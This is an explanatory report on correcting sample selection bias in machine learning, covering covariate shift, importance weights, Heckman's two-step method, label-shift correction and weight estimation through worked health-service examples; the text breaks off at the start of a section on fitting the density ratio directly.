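# Correcting sample selection bias by importance weighting, minimax training and model averaging, and when the corrections fail

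## The problem: training data selected from the wrong population

Sample selection bias occurs when the labelled training examples are not a random sample of the population the model will be used on. Each example pairs an input $x$, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, with a label $y$, such as whether the patient needed hospital care within a year. Models are usually trained by empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which picks the model with the lowest average loss on the training examples, where the loss is a number that grows as predictions get worse. ERM works well if the training examples resemble the cases the model will be used on. Econometricians named the problem, mostly because they work with surveys that people choose whether to answer. *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias* (Zadrozny, 2004) put it into the terms of machine learning.

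The training data come from the source distribution, but the model must work on the target distribution. Zadrozny links the two with a selection variable $s$, which is 1 for members of the target population that entered the training set and 0 for the rest. The developer sees only the examples with $s=1$, so the source distribution is the target distribution restricted to $s=1$. How bad the bias is, and whether it can be corrected, depends on what determines $s$.

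Clinic records can understate mortality when patients drop out of care. In *Estimated mortality on HIV treatment*, Holmes, Sikazwe and colleagues (2018) studied 165,464 adults on HIV treatment at 64 clinics in Zambia. Of these, 17% were lost to follow-up, meaning more than 90 days late for an appointment. Two-year mortality was 1.9% according to the programme's records. Health workers then tried to trace a random sample of the lost patients and found out whether three quarters of them were alive. Adding the deaths they found raised the estimate to 7.0%. Here $s=1$ means that the clinic knows what happened to the patient. The lost patients were a little younger than the whole group (a median of 36 years against 39) and more often male (40% against 36%), so $s$ was correlated with the inputs. It was also correlated with the label, because patients who die miss their next appointment.

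Survey respondents select themselves. In spring 2021, about 250,000 US adults a week answered a survey that recruited through Facebook and asked, among other things, whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared the answers with official counts and found that by May the survey overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited more carefully, was off by 4.2 points.

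The size of the big survey was no protection, and a little arithmetic shows why. The error of a sample average is exactly

$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between answering and the answer itself, $n$ of $N$ people respond, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the answer in the population. With 250,000 respondents out of 255 million adults the square root is about 32. If half the population has had the vaccine, $\sigma$ is 0.5, and a correlation of just 0.01 then produces an error of 16 points.

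Adjusting for known characteristics did not remove the large surveys' errors either. A Census Bureau survey weighted its respondents by race and education and still overestimated vaccine uptake by more than ten points. In *Big data, big problems* (2021), the operators of the Facebook survey accepted that it overestimated uptake, but objected that the analysis leaves out sources of error other than sampling, so some of the 17 points may not come from who answered. In *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data*, von Glasenapp (2025) checked German surveys against vaccination records and found a median error of 9.8 points among adults under 60, mostly overestimates. In those surveys, weighting generally brought the estimates closer to the truth.

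Institutions' decisions can also determine which data are labelled. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) gives examples from lending, hiring and medicine, where labels exist only for approved borrowers, hired applicants and tested patients. Sometimes the selection depends only on where data were available. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (Liu, Wang and Altman, 2026) cites the Epic Sepsis Model, whose developers trained it on data from three healthcare systems. Hospitals across the United States then adopted it, and critics found that it generalised poorly.

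### What selection may depend on

Zadrozny sorts the possibilities into four cases. The examples in the last column are illustrations, apart from the Zambian one.

| $s$ depends on | Condition | Missing-data name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $P(s \mid x,y)=P(s)$ | Missing completely at random | A lottery among all patients |
| The input | $P(s \mid x,y)=P(s \mid x)$ | Missing at random | A phone app that older patients rarely install |
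| The label | $P(s \mid x,y)=P(s \mid y)$ | No separate name in Zadrozny's list | A study that enrols every sick person and one healthy person in ten |
| Both | No simplification | Not missing at random | The Zambian clinics |

Selecting patients by lottery produces no bias. If selection depends only on the input, the training set has the wrong mix of inputs, but the labels among patients with the same input are in the right proportions. If selection depends only on the label, the mix of labels is wrong, and a developer can correct it if they know the label proportions in the target population. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) describes several methods for estimating those proportions when nobody has recorded them.

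Zadrozny writes that when selection depends on both the input and the label, one "cannot hope to learn" the relation between them from the selected sample. The exception is when other variables fully account for the selection and are recorded for everyone, including the people left out. Econometricians usually start from the hard case, where selection depends on both, and their best-known method for handling it is James Heckman's correction, which the next section covers.

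Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014), in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, worked out complete conditions for recovering conditional probabilities from selected data. As the theorem is stated in *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019), one can recover the probability of each label given the input from the selected data alone if and only if $s$ is independent of $y$ given $x$. When that condition fails, no algorithm can recover these probabilities without other data or further assumptions.

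Zadrozny argues that selection on the input is the most important case in practice when training classifiers, and most of the methods in the following sections assume it. The assumption is stronger than it seems, because the input must contain every variable that affects selection, even those that are useless for prediction. If doctors decide who receives a drug, a model of the drug's side effects needs whatever information the doctors used to decide. Zadrozny grants that the assumption will often fail, and defends it only as more realistic than assuming there is no bias. That defence is fair but modest. Adjusting the Census survey for several plausible variables left most of its error in place.

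Dropout from medical studies shows how hard it is to tell whether the assumption holds. In *Development of risk models of incident hypertension using machine learning*, Schjerven, Ingeström and colleagues (2024) built models to predict who in a Norwegian county would develop high blood pressure over 11 years. Of 35,626 eligible people, 12,687 missed the follow-up because they declined (7,879), had died (2,054) or had moved away. They differed from the people in the analysis on 16 of 18 input features. The researchers reweighted the training data to compensate, saw almost no change in test scores, and concluded that the selection had a negligible effect. But the test set also included only people who had attended the follow-up. Without outcomes for the others, the study could not have detected a dependence of $s$ on the label.

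### Covariate shift and support

Write $p_{\text{src}}$ and $p_{\text{tgt}}$ for the source and target distributions. When selection depends only on the input, knowing that an example entered the training set tells us nothing more about its label:

$$p_{\text{src}}(y \mid x) = p_{\text{tgt}}(y \mid x, s=1) = p_{\text{tgt}}(y \mid x).$$

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs differs between source and target, but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. Kimura and Hino trace the term to a 2000 paper by Hidetoshi Shimodaira. Covariate shift amounts to what survey statisticians call "missing at random", and *Machine Learning for the Production of Official Statistics* (2025), a study of Japanese labour data, treats the two as equivalent.

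Covariate shift can be mild or impossible to correct, depending on how the source and target inputs overlap. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives positive probability. Missing support means that part of the target's support has zero probability in the source, as when a trial bars everyone over 80 and doctors then use a model trained on its data for patients of 85. Mass mismatch means that the source and target cover the same inputs in different proportions, as when the trial admits people over 80 but few enroll.

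### The weighting identity

The quantity a developer wants to make small is the target loss, the average loss of a model $h$ over the target distribution. Nobody can compute it directly without target labels. Under covariate shift, though, one can rewrite it as an average over the source, where labels exist. With $\ell$ for the loss:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{\text{tgt}}\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big]
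&= \iint \ell(h(x),y)\; p_{\text{tgt}}(y \mid x)\; p_{\text{tgt}}(x)\; dy\, dx \\
&= \iint \ell(h(x),y)\; p_{\text{src}}(y \mid x)\; p_{\text{tgt}}(x)\; dy\, dx && \text{(same labels given inputs)} \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{\text{src}}\!\left[\frac{p_{\text{tgt}}(x)}{p_{\text{src}}(x)}\; \ell(h(x),y)\right] && \text{(no missing support)}
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line replaces the target's labels with the source's, which is valid only if the two agree at every input. The third line multiplies and divides by $p_{\text{src}}(x)$, so that density must be positive wherever the target has any probability mass.

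The ratio $w(x) = p_{\text{tgt}}(x)/p_{\text{src}}(x)$ is the importance weight. An input that is three times as common in the target as in the source gets a weight of three. The weight also equals $P(s=1)/P(s=1 \mid x)$, the overall chance of entering the training set divided by the chance for input $x$.

Zadrozny checked the formula in 2004 on records of charity donors, selecting people on higher incomes with probability 0.9 and people on lower incomes with probability 0.3. The average gift in the full data was 15.62. Over 1,000 random selections, the unweighted average was consistently too high because richer donors gave more. The weighted average centred on 15.62, with slightly more scatter. Zadrozny knew the selection probabilities exactly, which is rare outside an experiment.

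Both assumptions can fail. Ulichney and Coston note that the data cannot be used to test directly whether labels given inputs are the same in source and target, because the test would need the missing target labels. Gaps in coverage are easier to look for, since inputs are available from both. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proves that the identity holds if the source covers everything in the target, even if the source also contains inputs that the target lacks. If part of the target is missing from the source, and the loss is always positive, the weighted source loss is lower than the target loss for every model. The difference is exactly the loss on the missing region.

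### An example with three age bands

Suppose a health service wants to predict which of its patients will need hospital care within a year, and trains a model on volunteers who signed up through a phone app. Overall, 10% of patients signed up, but the rate was 35% in the youngest of three age bands, about 9.3% in the middle one and 0.4% in the oldest. Within each band, signing up is independent of the label. Age is a realistic choice because Liu and colleagues list it with sex and income among the likely drivers of selection in medical data.

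The developers must choose between two models. Model A performs very well on young people but poorly on old people, while model B is mediocre for all ages.

| | Youngest | Middle | Oldest | Average over source | Average over target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of source | 70% | 28% | 2% | | |
| Share of target | 20% | 30% | 50% | | |
| Importance weight | 0.29 | 1.07 | 25 | | |
| Error of model A | 5% | 10% | 40% | 7.1% | 24% |
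| Error of model B | 15% | 15% | 20% | 15.1% | 17.5% |

On the volunteers, model A's error is $0.70 \times 5 + 0.28 \times 10 + 0.02 \times 40 = 7.1\%$, compared with 15.1% for model B, so ERM would choose model A. On the patients it will be used for, model A's error is $0.20 \times 5 + 0.30 \times 10 + 0.50 \times 40 = 24\%$, and model B is clearly better at 17.5%. The two calculations differ only in the proportion of people in each band. Multiplying each volunteer's error by the importance weight turns the 7.1% into 24% and the 15.1% into 17.5%, as the identity implies, and the developers now choose model B.

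The correction makes error estimates noisier when they come from a finite sample. Among 1,000 volunteers, about 20 belong to the oldest band, and those 20 carry half of the total weight. Model A errs on about eight of them and model B on about four. Each mistake in this band moves the weighted error by 2.5 percentage points, so three fewer mistakes by model A would reverse the ranking. The effective sample size, covered in a later section, measures this fragility. It is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that the weighted sample is worth.

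All of this is mass mismatch, since every band has at least some volunteers. If nobody in the oldest band had signed up, there would be no error to multiply by 25. The weighted source error would then include only the first two bands. It would be 4% for model A and 7.5% for model B, far below the true 24% and 17.5%, and the developers would again choose the wrong model.

The rest of this report covers three methods. Importance weighting changes how much each training example counts. Minimax training replaces the average loss with the worst loss over a stated set of possibilities. Model averaging combines several models instead of relying on one.

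## Deciding whether a correction is needed and which kind applies

Some biased samples do no harm to training. The health service in the three-band example went wrong partly because it could only choose between model A, which did badly on old people, and model B, which was mediocre for everyone. Suppose it could also choose a model C that matches A in the two younger bands and B in the oldest. On the volunteers, model C's error is $0.70 \times 5 + 0.28 \times 10 + 0.02 \times 20 = 6.7\%$, compared with 7.1% for model A, so plain ERM now picks C. Model C is also the best of the three on the patients, at 14%. A model that is at least as good as its rivals at every input does at least as well as them under any mix of inputs. But the margin is thin, since among 1,000 volunteers A and C differ by about four mistakes, all in the oldest band.

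A developer with a biased sample needs to know whether any of the available models is correct for all inputs. They also need to know whether selection depends on the label, because if it does, a model that fits the source distribution perfectly can still be wrong on the target.

### Local and global learners

In 2004 Zadrozny sorted learning methods into two groups to try to settle when bias matters. As the training set grows, a local learner's output depends only on the probability of each label given the input, while a global learner's output also depends on the distribution of the inputs. Under covariate shift, a local learner should therefore end up with the same model whichever distribution it trains on.

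She classed logistic regression as local and naive Bayes as global. Logistic regression models the log-odds of a label as a linear function of the inputs, while naive Bayes estimates how each input is distributed within each label and multiplies the results as if the inputs were independent. Decision trees are also global, because they choose the splits that best separate the labels, and the best split depends on which examples are in the sample. A support vector machine finds the boundary with the widest gap between two labels. When the labels overlap, it needs a "soft margin", which trades the width of the gap against a sum of errors over the training examples. Crowded regions contribute more to that sum, so the soft-margin version is global too.

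Zadrozny tested four learning algorithms on Adult, a dataset of census records. She drew 50 biased and 50 unbiased training samples of each size, making people under 30 nine times as likely as older people to enter the biased ones. She then tested every model on the full test set.

| Learner | Zadrozny's group | What happened as the biased training set grew |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Local | Its disadvantage against unbiased training shrank |
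| Naive Bayes | Global | Its error rose |
| Soft-margin support vector machine | Global | Its error fell, but the disadvantage remained |
| Decision tree (C4.5) | Global | It did very well despite the bias |

The decision tree did not behave as predicted. Zadrozny guessed that the bias distorts the choice of splits but not the label proportions at the end of each branch.

Zadrozny soon revised the scheme with Fan, Davidson and a third co-author in *An Improved Categorization of Classifier's Sensitivity on Sample Selection Bias*. They pointed out that her original analysis had implicitly assumed that logistic regression can represent the true relation between input and label, and that naive Bayes and decision trees cannot. Her illustration of logistic regression even used labels drawn from a logistic curve. On the revised view, almost any learner can be local on one dataset and global on another.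 It is local if its model class, the set of models that training can choose from, contains the true relation. Otherwise the model is misspecified and the learner is global, meaning that the mix of inputs affects the result.

To show that naive Bayes can be local, Fan and colleagues generated data with 20 yes/no variables, where one variable determined the label's probability and a different one determined selection. Naive Bayes performed as well when trained on biased samples as on unbiased ones. They used a similar construction to show that decision trees can be local too.

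Fan and colleagues' evidence that logistic regression can be global is weaker. They trained classifiers on older newsgroup posts, tested them on newer ones, and compared the results with a random split. Logistic regression's error moved by at most half a percentage point in six comparisons, and in four of them it was lower with the biased sample. A decision tree's error rose from 10.5% to 20.3% when separating posts about the Middle East from posts about guns. Fan and colleagues also argued that selection here could depend only on the input, because each newsgroup had the same share of posts in training and test data. Equal shares don't establish this, because label probabilities can change at particular inputs in ways that cancel out overall.

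### Fitting a line to a curve

A small calculation makes the case for the revised rule better than the newsgroups do. Let the true relation be $y = x^2$ for $x$ between 0 and 1. The source density is $2(1-x)$, so most training inputs are small, and the target density is $2x$, so most inputs in use are large. The developer fits a straight line by least squares. Its slope is the covariance of $x$ and $x^2$ divided by the variance of $x$:

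$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{source:}\quad & \text{slope} = \frac{1/10 - (1/3)(1/6)}{1/6 - (1/3)^2} = \frac{2/45}{1/18} = 0.8, && \text{intercept} = \tfrac{1}{6} - 0.8\cdot\tfrac{1}{3} = -0.1 \\
\text{target:}\quad & \text{slope} = \frac{2/5 - (2/3)(1/2)}{1/2 - (2/3)^2} = \frac{1/15}{1/18} = 1.2, && \text{intercept} = \tfrac{1}{2} - 1.2\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} = -0.3
\end{aligned}
$$

| Line | Mean squared error on source | Mean squared error on target |
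|---|---|---|
| $0.8x - 0.1$ (best for source) | 1/300 | 1/60 |
| $1.2x - 0.3$ (best for target) | 1/60 | 1/300 |

On the target, the line fitted to the source data has five times the error of the best line. At $x=1$, where the true value is 1, it predicts 0.7 and the best line predicts 0.9. More source data would not help, because even an infinite sample gives a slope of 0.8. Weighting each example by $w(x) = x/(1-x)$ moves the fit to the best line, $1.2x - 0.3$, but the weights grow without limit near $x=1$ and make the fit noisy.

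The developer could add a squared term instead. The class $a + bx + cx^2$ contains the true relation, so least squares recovers $y = x^2$ from either distribution and weighting is unnecessary.

Real labels are noisy, and with noise the shift still costs something. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, worked out how much. Maximum likelihood is ERM with the negative log-probability of the observed label as the loss. If the class contains the truth, the target loss of the unweighted fit exceeds the best possible loss by an amount that shrinks, up to constants and logarithms, like

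$$\frac{\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\mathcal{I}_{\text{tgt}}\,\mathcal{I}_{\text{src}}^{-1}\right)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of source examples and each $\mathcal{I}$ is a Fisher information matrix, which measures how precisely data from that distribution pin down the model's parameters. For the quadratic class above, with equal noise at every input, the trace is 9. It would be 3 if source and target matched, so the developer needs about three times as much data. Weighting cannot win that back. Ge and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can beat the unweighted fit in this setting by more than a constant factor.

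The theorem assumes a loss with a single minimum and enough data for the number of parameters, but it does not require bounded importance weights. It covers linear and logistic regression. For misspecified models, weighted maximum likelihood is instead the best method in certain worst cases, as long as the weights are bounded. Hidetoshi Shimodaira reached similar conclusions in 2000, but only for infinitely large samples and only in comparison with other weighted fits.

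Ge and colleagues plausibly argue that large modern models are flexible enough to be approximately well specified. But a model that is approximately correct on the source can still make its largest errors where the source has the fewest examples, as the straight line does despite its mean squared error of 1/300 on the source.

### Flexible models

Most of the methods people use fall between straight lines and models that can represent anything. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) covers much of this range with one method, kernel ridge regression. This method fits a function by least squares with a penalty on complexity, and the choice of kernel sets the model class, from straight lines to very flexible curves.

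Let $f_{\text{tgt}}$ be the function in the class that comes closest to the truth on the target. A developer may train with any weights $v(x)$, right or wrong, including equal weights. Let $f_v$ be the closest function in the class for the distribution that those weights imply. Their theorem says that, with high probability, the trained model $\hat f_v$ satisfies

$$\lVert \hat f_v - f_{\text{tgt}} \rVert_{\text{tgt}} \;\le\; \underbrace{C\,n^{-a}}_{\text{shrinks with more data}} \;+\; \underbrace{\lVert f_v - f_{\text{tgt}} \rVert_{\text{tgt}}}_{\text{does not}}$$

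where $a$ is positive and $C$ depends on the weights and on how far apart the distributions are. In the straight-line example with equal weights, the squared distance between $f_v$ and $f_{\text{tgt}}$ is 1/75. Added to the 1/300 that no line can avoid, it gives the 1/60 in the table. If the class contains the truth, $f_v$ and $f_{\text{tgt}}$ are both equal to it, and the permanent error vanishes whatever the weights. The developer should then choose the weights that give the least noisy fit, and equal weights are a sensible choice.

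The simulation results in the same work are mostly consistent with this. Training inputs were centred on 0 and test inputs on 1.5. When the true curve was smooth and the kernel flexible, the best unweighted fit was slightly more accurate than the best weighted one. Weighting clearly helped with straight-line fits, and it also helped when the true curve was almost a step function, even with the flexible kernel. That kernel can approximate a step arbitrarily closely given unlimited data, but with a finite sample and a penalty on complexity, the model was still misspecified in practice.

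Another exception comes from work by Ma and others, cited by Ge and colleagues, on kernel methods whose function class contains the true function. Unweighted fitting was optimal when the importance weights were bounded. When the weights were unbounded but had a finite second moment, it was provably suboptimal, and fitting with truncated weights did better.

Data cannot prove that a model class contains the truth, as Fan and colleagues concede. But the theorem suggests a simple check, comparing a model trained with weights to one trained without. If the class is rich enough and the shift is a covariate shift, the two fits should differ only by noise. If a large sample gives slopes of 0.8 and 1.2, either a straight line is the wrong model or the weights are wrong. Agreement is less informative, because both fits can be wrong in the same way if selection depends on the label.

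Evaluation needs correction even if training does not, because an average over test examples always depends on the mix of inputs. Zadrozny argued for this reason that correcting the evaluation matters more than correcting the training. Model C was the right choice, but its error was 6.7% on the volunteers and 14% on the patients.

### Selection on the label

A richer model class does not help when selection depends on the label, because the source data then has the wrong label probabilities at a given input. A more flexible model will learn those wrong probabilities more accurately.

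The correction is easy if selection depends on the label alone. Fan and colleagues give the example of an income survey that people on high incomes are less inclined to answer. Within each label the inputs have the right distribution, so by Bayes' rule

$$p_{\text{tgt}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p_{\text{src}}(y \mid x)\,\frac{p_{\text{tgt}}(y)}{p_{\text{src}}(y)}.$$

Suppose a study enrols every sick person and one in ten healthy people. If 2% of the population is sick, about 17% of the participants will be. A model trained on the study might give someone a 50% chance of being sick, or odds of 1 to 1. Because the study included only a tenth of healthy people, the correct odds are 1 to 10, a chance of about 9%. In logistic regression, this correction subtracts $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ from the intercept and leaves the other coefficients unchanged. The developer could instead give each healthy participant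 ten times the weight of a sick one during training.

### Heckman's two-step method

Heckman's 1979 method can still recover a linear regression when selection depends on both the input and the label. It requires assumptions about the unrecorded causes of selection, as well as data on the people left out.

Suppose the health service wants to predict the number of days each patient will spend in hospital. A patient signs up for the app if the score $\gamma \cdot z + u$ is positive, and the number of days is $\beta \cdot x + v$. Here $z$ holds the recorded variables that affect signing up, $x$ holds those that affect hospital days, and $u$ and $v$ are unrecorded influences. Feeling unwell, for example, might make people less likely to install an app and more likely to need a hospital. Heckman assumed that $u$ and $v$ are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$. If $u$ has standard deviation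 1 and $v$ has standard deviation $\sigma$, the average among volunteers is

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid x, z, s=1] = \beta \cdot x + \rho\sigma\,\lambda(\gamma \cdot z), \qquad \lambda(t) = \frac{\phi(t)}{\Phi(t)},$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The function $\lambda$ is the inverse Mills ratio. It equals the average of $u$ among people who signed up with a recorded score of $t$. Someone whose recorded traits made signing up unlikely must have had a large $u$ to do it anyway.

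The procedure has two steps:

1. Using everyone, including the patients who did not sign up, fit a model of who signs up and compute $\lambda$ for each volunteer.
2. Using the volunteers, regress hospital days on $x$ and $\lambda$ together. The coefficient on $\lambda$ estimates $\rho\sigma$, and $\beta \cdot x$ without the $\lambda$ term gives predictions for the whole population.

When $x$ and $z$ contain the same variables, the regression can separate $\lambda$ from the ordinary effect of the inputs only because $\lambda$ is curved, and it is barely curved. As the chance of signing up goes from 16% to 84%, a straight line reproduces about 99% of the variation in $\lambda$. So in practice the method needs an exclusion restriction, meaning at least one variable that affects selection but has no direct effect on the outcome. The health service could create one by sending an invitation letter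 to a random half of its patients. The letter would change who signs up but is unlikely to change who needs a hospital. Most developers have to argue that a variable they did not randomise has no direct effect on the outcome, and they cannot check this with the selected data.

### Extending the idea to classifiers

Heckman's formula applies to a continuous outcome and a linear model. *A Robust Classifier under Missing-Not-At-Random Sample Selection Bias* (Mai, Du and colleagues, 2023) builds on William Greene's method, which estimates selection and a logistic regression jointly. In Greene's method, examples with missing labels contribute nothing to the updates of the classifier's coefficients. The paper's algorithm, BiasCorr, uses these examples too. It trains one model to predict which examples have labels and another, on the labelled examples, to predict the missing labels. It then gives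 every unlabelled example its predicted label and the average predicted chance of selection, and trains the final classifier on all the examples.

The tests used Adult, a German credit dataset and a survey of drug use. The table shows accuracy on test data.

| Training method | Adult | German credit | Drug use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with all labels | 86.6% | 72.7% | 69.1% |
| Logistic regression with selected labels | 62.4% | 69.3% | 66.8% |
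| Greene's method | 62.9% | 69.7% | 66.7% |
| BiasCorr, labels guessed by logistic regression | 69.8–70.1% | 71.1–71.6% | 67.8–69.2% |
| BiasCorr, labels guessed by a neural network | 85.7–85.8% | 71.0–71.3% | 67.4–67.8% |

BiasCorr appears to recover almost fully on Adult, but the tests were easier than the problem it is meant to solve. Mai and colleagues hid labels based on a recorded feature, never on the label itself. In Adult, they kept labels only for people with more than 12 years of education. If selection had depended on the label, the model that guesses the missing labels would have learned from the wrong label probabilities, and its guesses would have carried that error. Most of the gain on Adult came from using a neural network instead of logistic regression to guess the labels, which suggests that part of the original problem was an overly simple model class.

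### When recorded variables explain only part of the selection

Developers can rarely measure how much bias remains after a correction, because they don't have labels for the unselected cases. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, found a setting where every label is available. Language models often write out a chain of thought before answering, and researchers want to know whether the answer depends on it. One test is to change a step in the problem and check whether the model's answer changes accordingly. Some evaluations run this test only on problems the model originally got right, so the tested problems are a sample selected for correctness.

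Pan and Pan used arithmetic problems, for which a program can compute the right answer before and after the change, so they could score every problem, including those the model originally got wrong. GLM-5.3 responded properly to the change in 50.7% of 1,000 problems, but in 58.1% of those it had originally answered correctly. The gap of 7.4 points (95% interval 4.3 to 10.4) equals the covariance between answering correctly originally and responding properly to the change, divided by the share of problems originally answered correctly. This is another form of the survey-error identity from the previous section, and the correlation between the two outcomes is about 0.15.

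They then tried to remove the gap by weighting. Harder problems are less likely to enter the selected sample, so they weighted each correct answer by one over the estimated chance of answering correctly, given the problem's number of operations. This removed 23% of the gap when they estimated that chance with a logistic curve, and 34% when they estimated it separately for each number of operations. The largest weight was only 3.8, so a few heavily weighted examples do not explain why most of the gap remained.

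The number of operations does not account for the selection. Among problems with five, seven or eight operations, the gap within each group was still 7 to 8.5 points. But this is not evidence that most selection has causes nobody could record, because Pan and Pan adjusted for only this one variable. It is a crude measure of difficulty, as the model responded properly more often on problems with 11 operations than on those with three. Other features of the problems, such as how the operations depend on one another, might have explained more. The evidence is also narrow, since all the problems were arithmetic and only two of the four models with imperfect accuracy had gaps that were statistically significant on their own.

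The study shows that a sensible weighting can leave most of a bias in place with no sign of it in the selected data. Pan and Pan could detect the remaining bias only because they also had labels for the unselected examples. They advise scoring every example whenever possible. When it isn't possible, labelling a random sample of the people left out serves a similar purpose, as the Zambian health workers did when they traced lost patients.

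In drug discovery, for example, the reasons for leaving compounds out of the data can go unrecorded. Dunn and Beltran (2026), in *Beyond survivorship bias*, consider models that predict whether a compound is safe. Chemists discard many compounds before anyone tests them, sometimes because of a suspected mechanism of harm or an expert's judgement that no one writes down. Two compounds can then be equally unlike a model's training data, even though chemists overlooked one kind and repeatedly abandoned the other after warning signs. Weighting on chemical structure cannot distinguish them. Dunn and Beltran recommend reviewing old decisions to separate safety concerns from failed synthesis, weak potency and commercial reasons. They offer a framework rather than measurements, but developers can act on it by recording why each example was left out.

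### How often labels given inputs change

Even if nobody selected on the label, an unrecorded cause can make the distribution of labels given inputs differ between source and target. Suppose that, at a certain age, smokers have a 30% chance of needing hospital care and everyone else has a 10% chance. If 20% of the source and 50% of the target smoke, the risk at that age is 14% in the source and 20% in the target. Weighting by age does not remove this difference. Recording who smokes would restore covariate shift, because the risk given age and smoking status is the same in both.

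There is little evidence on how common this is. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) noted that researchers had paid little attention to shifts in tabular data, the rows and columns typical of medicine and credit scoring. The most direct evidence comes from the 2023 WhyShift benchmark by Jiashuo Liu, Tianyu Wang, Peng Cui and Hongseok Namkoong, who examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets and found that changes in labels given inputs were the most common kind. *When Shift Happens* (2025) attributes distribution shifts to confounding, meaning unrecorded causes like smoking in the example.

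Five datasets are too few to establish a general rate. Many of the shifts in WhyShift were between places, such as US states, where laws, prices and habits differ. There is less reason to expect such differences when a biased sample comes from a single population. The finding matters most to developers whose models are trained in one place and used in another, as happened with the Epic Sepsis Model.

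A developer with some labelled target examples can test directly for differences between the training and target data. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) presents DetectShift, which runs separate tests for changes in the distributions of the inputs, the labels, the inputs given the labels, and the labels given the inputs. It measures all four changes with the same type of statistic, so the developer can compare their sizes. A large change in the inputs with no detectable change in the labels given the inputs would favour importance weighting, although with few target labels the test may miss a change that matters.

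## Estimating the importance weights

Weighted training needs a value of $w(x)$ for every labelled example, and developers seldom know it. The obvious approach is to estimate the source and target densities separately and divide. Huang, Smola and colleagues, in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data*, warn against this, because a small error in a low source density produces a huge weight. The methods in this section avoid estimating either density. They all assume covariate shift and no missing support, and none of them needs target labels. They differ in the other data they need:

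| What the developer has, besides the labelled examples | How to get the weights |
|---|---|
| The selection probability of each example, as in a designed survey | Invert it |
| Inputs for everyone, selected or not, or published population shares | Count |
| An unlabelled sample from the target | Train a source-target classifier, or use kernel mean matching, KLIEP or uLSIF |

### Selection ratios

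Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, estimate the weight, $P(s=1)/P(s=1 \mid x)$, from counts. If $m$ of $n$ people entered the training set, and $m_x$ of the $n_x$ people with input $x$ did, then

$$\hat w(x) = \frac{m/n}{m_x/n_x}.$$

Suppose the health service has 10,000 patients, of whom 1,000 signed up. The oldest band has 5,000 patients and 20 volunteers, so each of those volunteers gets a weight of $0.1/0.004 = 25$.

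*Weighted Empirical Risk Minimization* (Vogel, Achab and colleagues, 2020) computes the weights without individual records from the target population. It needs only the population share $p_k$ of each group $k$, which could come from a census table. If $n_k$ of the $n$ training examples belong to group $k$, each example in that group gets the weight $p_k\,n/n_k$. A group can combine an input category with a label, so the formula also handles selection that depends on both, provided the developer knows how common each combination is in the target population.

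Weights estimated from counts can work better than the true weights. Suppose that by chance only 15 old patients sign up instead of 20. With the true weight of 25, their total weight is 375 when it should be about 500. The estimated weight rises to about 33, which keeps their share at half of the total weight.

Inputs such as blood pressure rarely repeat exactly, so the developer has to group similar values before counting. Wide groups hide differences in selection, but narrowing them leaves fewer people to count in each.

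### A classifier that tells source from target

With an unlabelled target sample, the developer can pool it with the training inputs, mark each row as source or target, and train a classifier to tell them apart. If there are $n_{\text{src}}$ and $n_{\text{tgt}}$ rows of each kind, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{target} \mid x)}{1-P(\text{target} \mid x)} = \frac{n_{\text{tgt}}\,p_{\text{tgt}}(x)}{n_{\text{src}}\,p_{\text{src}}(x)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w(x) = \frac{n_{\text{src}}}{n_{\text{tgt}}} \cdot \frac{P(\text{target} \mid x)}{1-P(\text{target} \mid x)}.$$

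Here is the calculation for the 1,000 volunteers and a random sample of 2,000 patients:

| | Youngest | Middle | Oldest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 700 | 280 | 20 |
| Target sample | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Probability of "target" | 36.4% | 68.2% | 98.0% |
| Odds | 0.57 | 2.14 | 50 |
| Weight (odds × 1,000/2,000) | 0.29 | 1.07 | 25 |

The classifier's probabilities have to be accurate, which is harder than getting the classes right. In the oldest band, a probability of 97% would cut the weight from 25 to 16, and 99% would raise it to 50. In the youngest band, a one-percentage-point error changes the weight by only about 0.01.

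The form of the classifier also matters, because plain logistic regression makes the logarithm of the weight a linear function of the inputs. In the example, that logarithm rises by 1.3 from the youngest band to the middle one and by 3.1 from the middle band to the oldest. A logistic regression with the band number as its only input couldn't reproduce these unequal increases, but one with a separate indicator for each band could.

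An easy mistake is to include only patients who did not sign up in the second group. The odds then give weights for those patients, not for all patients. In the youngest band, 1,300 non-volunteers and 700 volunteers give odds of 1.86, while the inverse of the sign-up rate is 2.86. Adding 1 to the odds gives the correct weight.

### Fitting the ratio directly

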